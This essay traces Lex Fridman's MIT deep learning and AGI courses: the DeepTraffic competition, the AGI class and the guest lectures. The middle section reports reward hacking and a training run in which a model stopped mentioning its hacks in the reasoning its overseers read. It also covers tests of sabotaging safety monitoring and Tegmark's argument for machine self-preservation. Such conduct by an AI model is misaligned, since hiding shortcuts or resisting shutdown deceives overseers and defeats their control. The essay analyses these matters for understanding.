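# Lex Fridman's MIT courses on deep learning and artificial general intelligence

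## The courses and the self-driving class they began with

Every January from 2017 to 2020, Lex Fridman, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), organised short lecture courses on artificial intelligence and put the recordings online for free. The first course, 6.S094, taught deep learning through the example of a self-driving car. A second, 6.S099, followed in 2018 and covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks.

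Fridman was not on the faculty. He finished a doctorate at Drexel University in 2014, worked briefly at Google, and in 2015 joined MIT's AgeLab, where he used large collections of driving data to study how people behave while driving. Most accounts call him a research scientist there, but a biography from 2017 or later, used for *Human-in-the-Loop*, his talk for MIT's computer science laboratory, lists him as a postdoc, so he may not have held the more senior title every year. After a 2019 study of Tesla's Autopilot, he left the AgeLab for an unpaid role in the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics. He presumably held that role when he gave his last January lecture in 2020.

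MIT's *Independent Activities Period* describes four weeks in January when staff and students are free of the regular timetable and can try things out. Under the 2026-27 rules in MIT's *IAP Subjects*, subjects that carry credit still go through the same approval as term-time ones, and a subject that runs once or only occasionally takes a special number. The S in 6.S094, the driving class's number, marks it as one of these, and the 6 stands for electrical engineering and computer science. One unit of credit represents about 14 hours of work during the month, and no student may earn more than 12 units, a limit that MIT's *For-Credit Subjects* confirms for January 2019. The driving class was therefore a small credit subject, with at most 168 hours of work. Present rules also require a department to apply for a permanent number if it wants to continue a subject after two runs. The driving class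 still had its special number in its third January.

MIT's *Lectures on Deep Learning, Robotics, and AI* lists 35 selected recordings. Seven date from 2017, five of them by Fridman. The 2018 list is the longest, with 17 lectures and talks divided between the driving class and the AGI class. In MIT's *Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2019), Fridman told the audience that 6.S094 was one part of a month-long series. Michael, a member of a Tesla owners' forum, wrote in *Lex Fridman* that students could also register for 6.S091 and 6.S093, and that anyone could walk in. The 2020 list has four lectures, one of them by Fridman, and none of the titles mentions cars.

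### Networks, objectives and rewards

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and another number called a bias, and turns the total into an output. In the second lecture of his 2017 MIT class, Fridman started with the oldest kind of unit, the perceptron, which outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it is not. If a perceptron has two inputs, a weight of −2 on each and a bias of 3, the total is 3 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and −1 when both are 1, so it outputs 0 only in the last case. Engineers call this operation NAND and can build any digital circuit from it. In a neural network, a training procedure can find the weights from examples, so nobody has to work them out by hand.

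Training needs a measure of success, called the objective, which the training procedure tries to raise or lower. Practitioners call it a "loss function" when lower is better and a "reward function" when higher is better. Fridman's example was a network that reads handwritten digits. It takes in 784 pixel values, passes them through a middle layer of 15 units and produces ten outputs, one per digit. For a picture of a 6, the correct output is a 1 in the place for 6 and a 0 everywhere else. The loss is the squared difference between the correct output and the network's output. Backpropagation then works backwards from the loss to find how much each weight contributed, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

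Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, which learn useful features from data instead of getting them from a human expert. Given photographs, the first layer typically learns to respond to edges, the next to corners and contours, and later ones to parts of objects. In his opening lecture of 2017, Fridman called deep learning "a PR term for neural networks". He dated the networks to the 1960s and credited the recent results mainly to faster computers, with help from larger data sets, better software and corporate money.

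Both examples so far are supervised learning, where someone supplies the right answer for every case. Reinforcement learning instead trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward, and the reward may come only now and then. Fridman showed a network that plays the video game Pong from the raw pixels. Nobody tells it whether a given move was good. Training makes every move from a won game more likely, including the bad ones, and every move from a lost game less likely. Good moves appear more often in wins than in losses, so training gradually favors them, and after some 200,000 games the network can beat the computer opponent. Fridman also pointed out that a person would need only a sentence or two of instructions.

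A small example from the second lecture shows how much a robot's best plan depends on its objective. The robot moves around a room of 12 squares, where one corner is worth +1 and the square below it is worth −1. When it tries to go up, it succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise slips left or right. Changing only the reward or penalty for each step changes the best plan. With a penalty of 0.04 per step, the robot should take a cautious detour around the bad square. With a penalty of 2, it should get out as fast as possible, even through the −1 square if necessary. If each step instead earns a small reward, it should wander forever and never reach the goal.

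### A driving class for beginners

The course was designed for people new to machine learning, but also for researchers who wanted a practical overview, according to the course description that JetsonHacks' *Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* reprinted in January 2018. The first syllabus, preserved in Class Central's *6.S094*, lists five lectures. The first was an introduction, and the next three covered reinforcement learning for planning a car's movements, convolutional networks for images, and recurrent networks for sequences. The fifth was about cars that share the driving with a person. Chris Gerdes of Stanford also gave a guest talk on policy and vehicle safety, and Sertac Karaman of MIT gave one on motion planning.

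Students needed only a Chrome browser for the main project, DeepTraffic. A second project, DeepTesla, was to build a network that turns a single image into a steering angle, using video of the road ahead from a Tesla. In 2018 the competitions were DeepTraffic, SegFuse and DeepCrash.

Fridman organised the opening lecture around whether driving is more like chess or more like conversation. If it is like chess, engineers can write down the lanes, the obstacles, the rules and a short list of moves, and a program can search for good ones. He thought Google's self-driving car worked roughly this way, using very accurate sensors and a three-dimensional map. If driving is more like conversation, a car also has to reason about other people and communicate with them, and he knew of no good mechanism for reasoning in neural networks. He left the question open but gave figures to show how little room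 there is for error. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. In Google's report on its test cars for 2014 and 2015, control went back to the human driver 341 times.

Fridman's answer to the gap was to rely on the human driver. He argued that cars that drive themselves part of the time might lead to full self-driving, and that such a car has to detect whether its driver is looking at the road, sleepy or even in the seat before it hands over control. He called inward-facing sensors badly under-studied. They were also part of his own research, and his *Human-in-the-Loop* talk drew on more than 100,000 miles and a billion video frames of people driving Teslas. He kept this emphasis in 2018, when the course had a whole lecture on sensing humans. In that year's opening lecture, as MIT recorded it, he spoke of cars that earn the trust of their passengers and of the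 pedestrians and cyclists around them.

### DeepTraffic

For the competition, Fridman treated driving as a problem like chess. DeepTraffic is a simulated highway that runs in a web browser, with seven lanes, 20 cars and a speed limit of 80 mph. The competitor's neural network controls one car, drawn in red, and the aim is to give it the highest possible average speed.

The program divides the road into cells, each about a third of a car's length, and assigns each one a speed. This is 80 for an empty cell and the car's own speed for an occupied one. The number is in effect the speed the red car could manage there, so an area of high numbers is a good place to go. The cells under the red car hold a far larger value to distinguish them. Competitors decide how many lanes to either side and how many cells ahead and behind the network receives, and whether to include earlier moments. In the 2017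 demonstration, the input was 135 numbers.

Every 30 frames, about the time a lane change takes, the car can accelerate, slow down, move left, move right or carry on as before. The other cars choose from the same five actions at random, with the odds weighted to make their driving look plausible. They seldom change lanes unless they are stuck.

Cars in the game never crash, because a separate piece of ordinary code, the safety system, checks the grid and overrides any choice that would cause a collision. According to the project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *DeepTraffic* reproduces, a car four cells behind another slows to match it whatever the network has chosen, and a car cannot change lanes while a neighbour is in the way. Fridman compared the system to adaptive cruise control, and included it because the game would otherwise have had to simulate crashes. Competitors' networks therefore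 learned how to get through slow traffic but nothing about avoiding accidents.

The learning method is deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action in each situation. Plain Q-learning does the same with a table. For every situation *s* and action *a* the table holds an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to come. The car takes action *a*, receives a reward *r* and ends up in a new situation *s′*. The program then corrects the old estimate:

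Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α × ( *r* + γ × max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*) )

Here "max" means the highest estimate among the actions *a′* available to the car in the new situation. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate.

In an invented example, the car changes lanes and receives a reward of 1. The discount is 0.9, the best action in the new situation has an estimated value of 8, and the current estimate for the lane change is 7.5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, so the current estimate is 0.7 too low. A learning rate of 0.1 raises it to 7.57. A rate of 1 would raise it to 8.2, and a rate of 0 would leave it unchanged.

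A table stops being practical once there are many situations. Fridman gave the example of an Atari game, where four greyscale frames, each 84 pixels square with 256 shades per pixel, allow more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a network that takes the situation as input and outputs one estimate per action. The squared error (0.49 in the invented example) becomes the loss that training reduces. The idea was decades old, according to the slides for a later MIT computing course, but in 2013 the AI company DeepMind got it to work well on Atari games. DeepMind's main innovation was to store past experience and train on samples of it. Fridman also taught the trick of keeping the network that computes the target fixed for about a thousand steps, because otherwise the target changes with every correction. The car also has to take some actions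 at random, many at first and fewer later, or it will never discover anything better than the actions it first settles on.

All of this ran in the visitor's browser on ConvNetJS, a library by Andrej Karpathy, who had since moved from Stanford to OpenAI. In the live demonstration, the untrained car drove at 2 mph while the other cars passed it. After a short training run, it averaged 56.56 mph. MIT students had to reach 65 mph for credit, and in 2018 Fridman told them that winning would take more than 70.

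In 2017 the official scoring server ran each network ten times and took the median of the average speeds. Scores still depended partly on luck, and competitors could resubmit the same network hoping for a better score, so the organisers switched to the median of 500 short runs for 2018. The new version also let competitors put copies of their network in several cars at once, up to ten according to the lecture and 11 according to the documentation. Each copy controlled its car independently. EthicalCar, a project in the AGI class, adapted the same game.

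### What the submissions showed

*DeepTraffic* (Fridman, Jenik and Terwilliger, 2018) treated the competition as a very large search for good hyperparameters, the settings a person chooses before training, such as network size or learning rate. The later version of the paper reports 24,013 submissions and 96.6 years of simulated driving. The first version reported the same driving time for only 13,417 submissions, so the 96.6 years probably covers only those submissions.

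Early on, many competitors were sure that no car could average more than 73 mph. After someone did, 74 became the supposed limit. Scores levelled off near 76, and the top score in the first version of the paper was 76.29. Nobody, including the organisers, knew what the best possible strategy was. Small groups formed online to share the work of trying out settings, and more than once one person broke through a plateau and others soon caught up.

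Larger and deeper networks did better but needed longer training, and very large inputs brought diminishing returns. Looking far ahead helped a great deal. Looking behind helped only up to about five cells, and looking sideways only up to three lanes, which is enough to cover the whole road from the middle lane, where the best cars tended to stay. Raising γ, which gives distant rewards more weight, nearly always went with higher speeds. A discount of 0.9 gives weight to roughly the next ten decisions and 0.99 to roughly the next hundred, and getting around a cluster of slow cars can take many moves.

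The result on memory surprised the organisers most. Networks that received only the present moment did best, although other work on reinforcement learning commonly feeds in several past frames. The game may explain this. A network playing an Atari ball game needs earlier frames to tell which way the ball is moving, but the DeepTraffic grid already contains the speed of every car in view. Those cars also choose their moves largely at random, so past frames add little information. There is no reason to expect the same result on a real road, where a driver who has drifted twice may well drift again.

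All these findings are limited because competitors chose their own settings. The people who built big networks may also have been the ones who trained longest, submitted most often or copied a successful configuration from a friend. The documentation mentions clusters of very similar entries. A plot of speed against network size therefore shows that the two were correlated, but not how much speed a bigger network would have added with everything else held constant. To measure that, the organisers would have had to vary one setting at a time, which their simulator would have allowed.

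The first version of the paper also claimed that a faster red car speeds up the traffic around it. When the red car drove like the others, traffic flowed at 51.7 mph, and average speeds rose as the red car got faster. Fridman and colleagues limited this claim to one clever car among many random ones, and the later version's conclusion no longer mentions it.

The paper also contains an arithmetic error. According to the paper, ranking two good networks reliably takes at least ten million simulated steps, or 100 evaluation runs. But a figure caption gives 10,000 steps per run, which would make one million. The caption is most likely missing a zero, because the first version elsewhere describes runs of 100,000 steps, and 100 of those make ten million. The later version repeats the 10,000 figure.

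Fridman acknowledged that the game did not carry over to real roads. In MIT's 2018 lecture on reinforcement learning, he pointed out that a real car cannot learn from scratch, since it would have to crash millions of times first. As far as he knew, Waymo's cars and Boston Dynamics' robots used no deep reinforcement learning and relied mostly on older methods of planning and optimisation.

Fridman worried more about the objective. In the first lecture of 2017 he had shown a result from OpenAI, where researchers trained a network on a boat-racing game that awards points for collecting objects along the course. The boat never finished the race. It kept circling, on fire and bumping into walls, to collect the same few objects because that earned more points. When a student asked what the equivalent would be for a car, Fridman gave the example of an unavoidable crash in which the car must protect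 either its driver or someone else. He said that designers who refuse to decide still build in some preference through their data, and may not find out what it is until they see it in action. A year later he told the class that the AGI course, two weeks away, would cover how to design reward functions that lead to safe behaviour.

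## How the 2018 AGI class framed its subject

Fridman opened the AGI class, 6.S099, on the evening of 22 January 2018 with a lecture that is online as *MIT AGI*. On the course page, which Tencent Cloud's *2018MIT课程:通用人工智能* (2018) reproduces, the organisers promised "an engineering approach" to research that might lead to human-level intelligence, and listed safety and ethics under additional topics. Fridman spent much of the lecture explaining why he put the engineering first.

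### The case for starting with the methods

Fridman thought discussions of AGI focused too much on what would happen after someone built a human-level system, for instance whether robots would kill everyone or free everyone from unpleasant work. He considered such questions important but called the approach black box reasoning, because it leaves out how the system works, which he wanted the class to examine.

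Fridman argued that current methods are very far from human-level intelligence and that getting there would take a major breakthrough. He thought people disagree about the effects on society mainly because they disagree about how hard a human-level system is to build. He therefore considered it unconstructive to discuss safety and ethics without also studying the methods in depth.

To show how far away the goal was, Fridman compared the brain, which he put at about 100 billion neurons and 1,000 trillion connections, with ResNet-152, a large image-recognition network he put at 60 million connections. By that count, the brain has about 17 million times as many connections. It also learns continuously, whereas engineers usually train a network once and then use it. Networks at the time still needed large amounts of data labelled by people, and they had trouble applying what they had learned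 to new kinds of task. Deep learning could already recognise what was present in raw sensor data, but Fridman considered it an open question whether a system could also learn the remaining steps, from recognition through reasoning to action.

The middle step of the argument is the weakest because it conflates how hard AGI is to build, which affects when it will arrive, with how it works, which affects what it will do. Two people could agree that AGI will take 30 years to build and still disagree about whether it will be dangerous.

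Fridman also stated his conclusion in a weaker and a stronger form. At one point he said only that people should not discuss safety without "also" considering the methods, which few researchers would dispute. A little later he said that the class needed to explore how far away AGI is "before" considering its impact on society, which is a much stronger claim because it postpones the discussion of safety.

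His own caveats count against the stronger claim. He said a few breakthroughs, or even one, could change everything, and he compared researchers to people feeling their way around a dark room for a light switch without knowing how big the room is. He also said people adopt new technologies faster every decade, so a new idea could have widespread effects overnight. If so, anyone who waits to understand the methods before thinking about safety may run out of time.

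He also showed a joke from Twitter in which a Google intern writes a simple loop that tries out settings for a neural network, and the press reports that Google's AI has created its own baby AI. Fridman wanted students to see through such headlines, but also to recognize that simple code can do harm. He brought up the scientists who built nuclear weapons in the Second World War and told the class that saying "I'm just a scientist" is a flawed way of thinking.

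Fridman's last qualification was that objectives are "deeply flawed", because people write them, once a system leaves the laboratory for a world where the right answers aren't given. His self-driving car class had already seen an example in the boat-racing game.

### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made an argument about safety that hardly depends on the method. He made it in *Max Tegmark*, a conversation Fridman recorded for the AGI class that became the first episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Tegmark was answering a question about whether an AGI needs a body, not responding to the lecture, but his argument is directly relevant to it.

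He credited the argument to Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others. People normally build a machine with some goal. A very intelligent machine with an open-ended goal will break it down into smaller ones, and one of these will almost always be to stay in working order, because a broken machine can't achieve its goal. Tegmark's example was a robot sent to buy food and cook an Italian dinner. If a mugger attacks it on the way, it has a reason to run or fight back, even though it has no fear of death. A machine with a more ambitious goal is also likely to seek more resources.

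This argument doesn't mention neural networks, so if it is right, people can say something useful about the safety of AGI without knowing how the system works inside. But Tegmark limited the claim. He thought AGI need not have the survival instinct that evolution gave animals. He also doubted that AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, feared being turned off, since it does not even understand the concept.

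The robot in the 12-square room from the driving class suggests that "almost always" also depends on what the goal rewards. When each step carried a heavy penalty, the robot did best by ending the run at once, so a machine with that objective would have no reason to keep itself running.

A more basic reply favours Fridman. Tegmark's argument starts with someone putting a goal into the machine, but nobody does that directly with a trained network. The designers choose an objective and a training procedure, and what the finished system pursues depends on the behaviour that training happened to reinforce. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) attempts to measure this by introducing a mathematical framework for working out which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. The paper, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, says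 that qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion.

A 2026 accident at Google is a fair test. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to this written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

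During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model failed to mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model wrote about hacking at a roughly constant rate.

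This supports the reply to Tegmark, because one detail of the training setup seems to have determined whether the model kept quiet about its shortcuts. Someone who knew only that the model was capable and had a goal could not have told the two runs apart. But the direction of the result is unsurprising, because one would expect from incentives alone that penalising what an inspector can see makes less of it visible. The comparison also covers only two runs, and neither is evidence about self-preservation. On a question closer to Tegmark's, Dragan and Popa reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

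General arguments like Tegmark's are useful for deciding what to test for, and they were available in 2018, long before there was a system to test. Whether a particular model behaves that way depends on its training. Fridman's weaker claim still holds, but I think this undermines most of the stronger one.

### How far "very far" was

Fridman gave no date for AGI. He said human-level intelligence was very far away, but added that the distance might not be one of time, so even very fast progress could not strictly refute his estimate. Still, most listeners would have understood "very far" to mean a long wait, and measurements now exist that give some idea of the pace of progress.

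The best-known measurements come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Of the models measured, the language model GPT-2 (2019) is closest in date to the lecture. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives its horizon as two seconds. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. That is almost 50,000 times GPT-2's horizon, but the comparison is only a rough guide because the newer tasks are harder and different.

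The tasks are mostly software problems with checkable answers, so they cover much less than human-level intelligence. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) covers the weaker results. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

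Critics have questioned the horizons too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google, using the stricter standard of 80% success. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human completion times behind the chart, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The speed of progress is therefore better established than the horizons themselves, which a systematic error in the human times could make 2.3 times too long or too short.

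Tegmark suggested a different marker, telling Fridman that the biggest change would come when machines became better than people at AI research, because progress would no longer have to wait for human development cycles. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how close Anthropic is to this. Summarising it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. In its own October report, Google wrote that it had found no significant end-to-end acceleration and that people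 remained involved even where AI had taken over parts of the work.

"Very far" has held up poorly as an estimate of time, at least for software. Fridman's hedge has held up better, though progress has not much resembled finding a light switch. METR's chart shows a fairly steady climb over several years. A series of separate breakthroughs could produce such a curve, but no single one stands out on it.

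### DreamVision and ANGEL

Registered students had to enter one of three competitions. They also had to submit five links to VoteAI, a site that collected material about AGI, and vote on ten. According to the course page, the projects were meant to build intuition about the limits of current machine learning and how to overcome them.

DreamVision was about creativity. It started from Google's DeepDream, which alters a picture to bring out the patterns a neural network detects in it. Students applied the idea to video and blended several streams to mix what Fridman called dream and reality. The organisers supplied working code. People on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, were to choose the most beautiful result.

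ANGEL, short for Artificial Neural Generator of Emotion and Language, was a variation on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, but it used facial expressions instead of words. Students trained a recurrent network to move the 26 muscles of an animated face. Each face had ten seconds to impress a viewer, who then chose between it and another face. Fridman and his teaching assistants also planned to enter, using software that mapped their own expressions onto the same kind of face. He said they had only just built the system and did not know whether it could make anyone feel anything.

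A win in ANGEL would show that a face was convincing, which may be weak evidence of intelligence. Fridman knew this, and in the same lecture he called Sophia, a humanoid robot popular with the press, an art exhibit built on trivial technology. He thought Sophia showed how easily a face and a little wit persuade people that a robot is intelligent.

### EthicalCar and the price of a pedestrian

The third project, EthicalCar, added unpredictable pedestrians to DeepTraffic, where competitors had to optimize only for speed. Competitors now had to decide how much speed to give up to avoid hitting people, and write that decision into the objective.

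In an invented example, policy A averages 76 mph and hits 0.02 pedestrians per run, or one every 50 runs. Policy B averages 70 mph and hits 0.001, or one every 1,000 runs. Policy C averages 40 mph and hits nobody. Each policy's score is its average speed in mph minus *w* times its number of hits per run, where *w* is the number of points deducted for each pedestrian hit.

| Cost of a hit (*w*) | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
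|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| 100 | 74 | 69.9 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 56 | 69 | 40 |
| 100,000 | −1,924 | −30 | 40 |

B scores higher than A once *w* exceeds 6 / 0.019, or about 316, because A's 0.019 extra hits then outweigh its 6 mph advantage. C scores higher than B once *w* exceeds 30,000. None of the three is better than another on both speed and hits. Engineers call a set of options like this a Pareto front, and Fridman used the term for the trade-off in EthicalCar.

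He told the class that this was an engineering question, not an ethical one. He argued that a car has to get people to their destination quickly, and that the US government and insurance companies already put a price on human life. He then told the students, "We put that power in your hands."

Engineers can find the three policies and measure how often each one hits somebody, but they can't determine *w* by engineering alone. Using the government's figure for the value of a life would leave that choice to the government, and someone would still have to decide what the passengers' time is worth. Leaving pedestrians out of the objective is the same as setting *w* to zero, which selects A. A fixed limit on hits doesn't avoid the problem either. If the limit is one hit in 500 runs, the fastest permitted policy is B, which is also the choice for any *w* between 316 and 30,000.

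Fridman was right that the number has to go somewhere in the code, whether or not the programmer thinks of it as ethics. He had said much the same in the driving class about designers who refuse to decide. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), US regulators had also acknowledged that self-driving cars could favour some outcomes without being explicitly programmed to. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, went further, arguing that design choices about how a car learns matter far more morally than the rare dilemmas that get most of the attention. On that view, EthicalCar was a good exercise but was misnamed.

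One proposal was to ask the public. EthicalCar drew on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. More than four million people visited it between June 2016 and December 2017, according to MIT Media Lab's *Your future car's moral compass*. Iyad Rahwan, one of its creators, and colleagues then built a system that picks the victim the average voter would choose, according to The Outline. But the votes only cover who should die once a death is unavoidable, not how much slower everyone should drive to make such moments rarer, which is what *w* measures.

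Tegmark wanted to begin with rules that nearly everybody accepts, such as that a car should refuse to drive into pedestrians on purpose. Beyond those, he asked whose values a machine should have and did not want "a bunch of dudes in some tech company" to decide, though in EthicalCar each competitor decided alone.

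## What the guest lecturers said about intelligence and risk

MIT's list of recordings includes eight guest talks from the AGI class. The speakers were Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, Ray Kurzweil of Google, Lisa Feldman Barrett and Nate Derbinsky of Northeastern University, Stephen Wolfram of Wolfram Research, Richard Moyes of the non-profit Article 36, Marc Raibert of Boston Dynamics and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. The advance schedule, which Tencent Cloud copied, did not include Wolfram or Moyes, but it listed Andrej Karpathy, by then director of AI at Tesla, for a talk on deep learning on 29 January.

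The list has no recording of Karpathy. In the opening lecture, MIT's *Artificial General Intelligence*, Fridman still announced Karpathy as a speaker, along with Wolfram and Moyes, whom he had added. Tenenbaum still expected Karpathy a day later. The list is only a selection, so it is unclear whether Karpathy cancelled or spoke without a published recording. Two lectures Fridman had planned to give, on the Turing test and on human-centred AI, are also missing from the list.

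Safety took up a small part of the programme. One of the eight topics Fridman named for the two weeks was AI safety, which he tied to autonomous weapons. Moyes was the only guest whose subject was a safety topic. Wolfram spent about ten minutes on how to tell an AI what people want, Sutskever spent his last few minutes on a similar problem, and Kurzweil discussed catastrophic risk when an audience member asked about it.

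### A billion examples

In the early 1960s, as a teenager, Kurzweil took printed letters to Cornell to test the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt was promoting there. It read one typeface perfectly and failed on the others. Rosenblatt told him that feeding the output of one perceptron into another, and then another, would fix this, but Rosenblatt died nine years later without having tried it. In *Future of Intelligence*, Kurzweil told the class that the idea was right, but that it took decades to get enough computing power and a mathematical fix that made many layers trainable.

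Kurzweil's main complaint about deep learning was the amount of data it needs. He quoted a motto that "life begins at a billion examples", and said Google's billion examples were one reason he worked there. DeepMind had found a way around the problem for the board game Go. Its program AlphaGo first learned from about a million human moves, which he said made it only a fair player, and then generated the rest of its data by playing against itself.

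This approach works only if a computer can simulate the situation. Go is easy to simulate because its rules fit on one page. Waymo's cars had driven 3.5 million real miles, which was enough to build a simulator in which they drove a billion more. Biology had no simulator that good. Language looked even harder, because the billions of available sentences had no labels, and labeling them would require more language, which the machine couldn't understand either.

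Kurzweil thought hierarchy was the missing ingredient. In his account, the neocortex, the thin outer layer of the brain that does the thinking, consists of about 300 million copies of one module, each with about 100 neurons. Every module learns a simple sequence, and its output becomes the input of another module. He relied partly on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who had found the same repeating pattern in every region of the neocortex he examined. Kurzweil also pointed out that people can't recite the alphabet backwards unless they learn that as a new sequence. His team at Google arranged deep learning modules in a similar hierarchy to suggest short replies to emails. He admitted that nobody fully understood how the brain builds its hierarchy.

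Tenenbaum, who studies how people learn so much from so little, had made a related complaint the evening before in *Building machines that see, learn, and think like people*. He granted that deep learning had come close to solving pattern recognition, but argued that intelligence is mostly about modelling the world, which includes explaining what one sees, imagining things that don't exist yet and planning how to bring them about.

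Tenenbaum illustrated the gap with a Microsoft system that writes captions for pictures. Its caption for an empty mountain described a group of people, because the photographs it had learned from were full of people. Another picture showed Barack Obama secretly pressing his foot on the scale while a man weighed himself, and the system captioned it as a group of people next to a man in a suit and tie. To get the joke, a viewer has to know how a scale works, and that the man on it can't see the foot but the onlookers can. Tenenbaum took the example from a blog post by Karpathy, who had told him by email that the field had made little progress on it since. Tenenbaum admitted that he chose some of the captions because they were funny.

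Children, by contrast, cope well with situations they have hardly encountered before. In an experiment by the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, 18-month-olds saw a man with his arms full get stuck at a closed cabinet, and some of them opened it for him. Tenenbaum wanted to find out what babies start with and how they learn, and then build machines that start and learn the same way. He planned to concentrate on vision for five to ten years and thought the larger goals, such as creativity and consciousness, might take 50 years. He did not rule out that industry's methods would achieve these goals, but he thought his own approach was more promising.

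### Circuits, tasks and opponents

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its research director at the time, was much more confident in the existing method. In *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, he started from a theorem that the shortest program that reproduces a set of data also makes the best predictions from it. For example, a one-line program can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, and it also gives the next digit. A million random digits have no such program, and nothing can predict what comes next. Finding the shortest program is infeasible in practice, because changing one line inside a loop can change everything the program does, so nothing indicates whether a search is getting closer.

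A neural network is a circuit, and changing a weight slightly usually changes the output slightly. Backpropagation can therefore improve the circuit in small steps until it fits the data. Sutskever called this "the miraculous fact on which the rest of AI stands". The circuit must also be able to compute something useful, and he thought deep networks could, because a network with 50 layers is in effect a parallel computer that runs for 50 steps. Even a network with two hidden layers can sort a list of numbers.

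The theorem only partly explains why deep learning works in practice, because backpropagation finds a circuit that fits the data but not necessarily the smallest one. Sutskever said that it is easy to construct data sets on which the search fails. He offered no guarantee for ordinary data: "we just try gradient descent anyway, and somehow it works."

He then turned to meta-learning, or learning to learn, in which each training example is a whole task rather than a single case, such as a labeled picture, as in ordinary training. The network might receive ten solved cases of a new task and have to solve an eleventh. After training on many tasks, it can learn a similar one from ten cases.

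OpenAI used meta-learning to train a network in simulation that could control a real robot. No simulator gets friction and weight exactly right, so the researchers varied them between runs without giving the network the values, so it had to infer them by trying different actions. On a real robot, it pushed a hockey puck to its target much better than a network trained without the variation. Sutskever called meta-learning a beautiful idea that "doesn't really work, but it kind of works". Its weakness is that new tasks have to resemble the training tasks. He compared this to leaving school for a job, where only some of what one has learned is useful.

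Another OpenAI technique, hindsight experience replay, lets a robot learn even when it almost never achieves its goal. If the robot tries to push the puck to one spot and the puck ends up at another, the training procedure also treats the attempt as a successful example of reaching the second spot.

Self-play excited him most. A system that trains against copies of itself always has an opponent about as good as it is, so it wins and loses often enough to learn. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon had shown this in 1992 with a tiny network. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 went from random play to beating the world champion one-on-one in about five months. Self-play lets researchers "turn compute into data" because more computing power allows more games, and every game is new training data.

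Some of the skills carried over to other tasks. Simulated wrestlers trained only to push each other out of a ring could afterwards keep their balance against random shoves. But Sutskever said it was hard to control which skills would appear, and he thought the biggest open question was how to get skills that are useful to people.

He also speculated about a society of such agents. He believed human brains grew because dealing with other clever humans came to matter more than dealing with lions, and he expected agents in a rich enough world to develop language, trade and politics. If general intelligence comes from this kind of social life, and if the Dota bot's pace of improvement carries over, the agents' competence should rise very fast. It is doubtful that the pace would carry over, because Dota, unlike most of what people do, has a clear winner and runs on a computer.

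Sutskever was also less enthusiastic about hierarchy than Kurzweil, at least in reinforcement learning. He showed an experiment in which a simulated bug solved mazes faster once it had learned three basic movements it could combine, but said none of the field's convincing results so far had used a hierarchy.

### What deep learning turned out to need

After the talk, an audience member called the state of language generation "pretty abysmal" and asked what might help. Sutskever agreed that language was far from solved, but said just making existing models larger and deeper would go "surprisingly far", and that the computing power to do it would arrive soon. He was right. OpenAI's GPT-2 followed a year later, and much larger models came after that.

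Kurzweil's labelling problem went away because language models train by predicting the next word, so the text itself provides the labels. The models didn't need a hand-designed hierarchy either, although networks with many layers do form their own. Meta-learning survived in a form that anyone can use by putting a few solved examples into the prompt. However, machines learned language from what people had written rather than from a society of agents.

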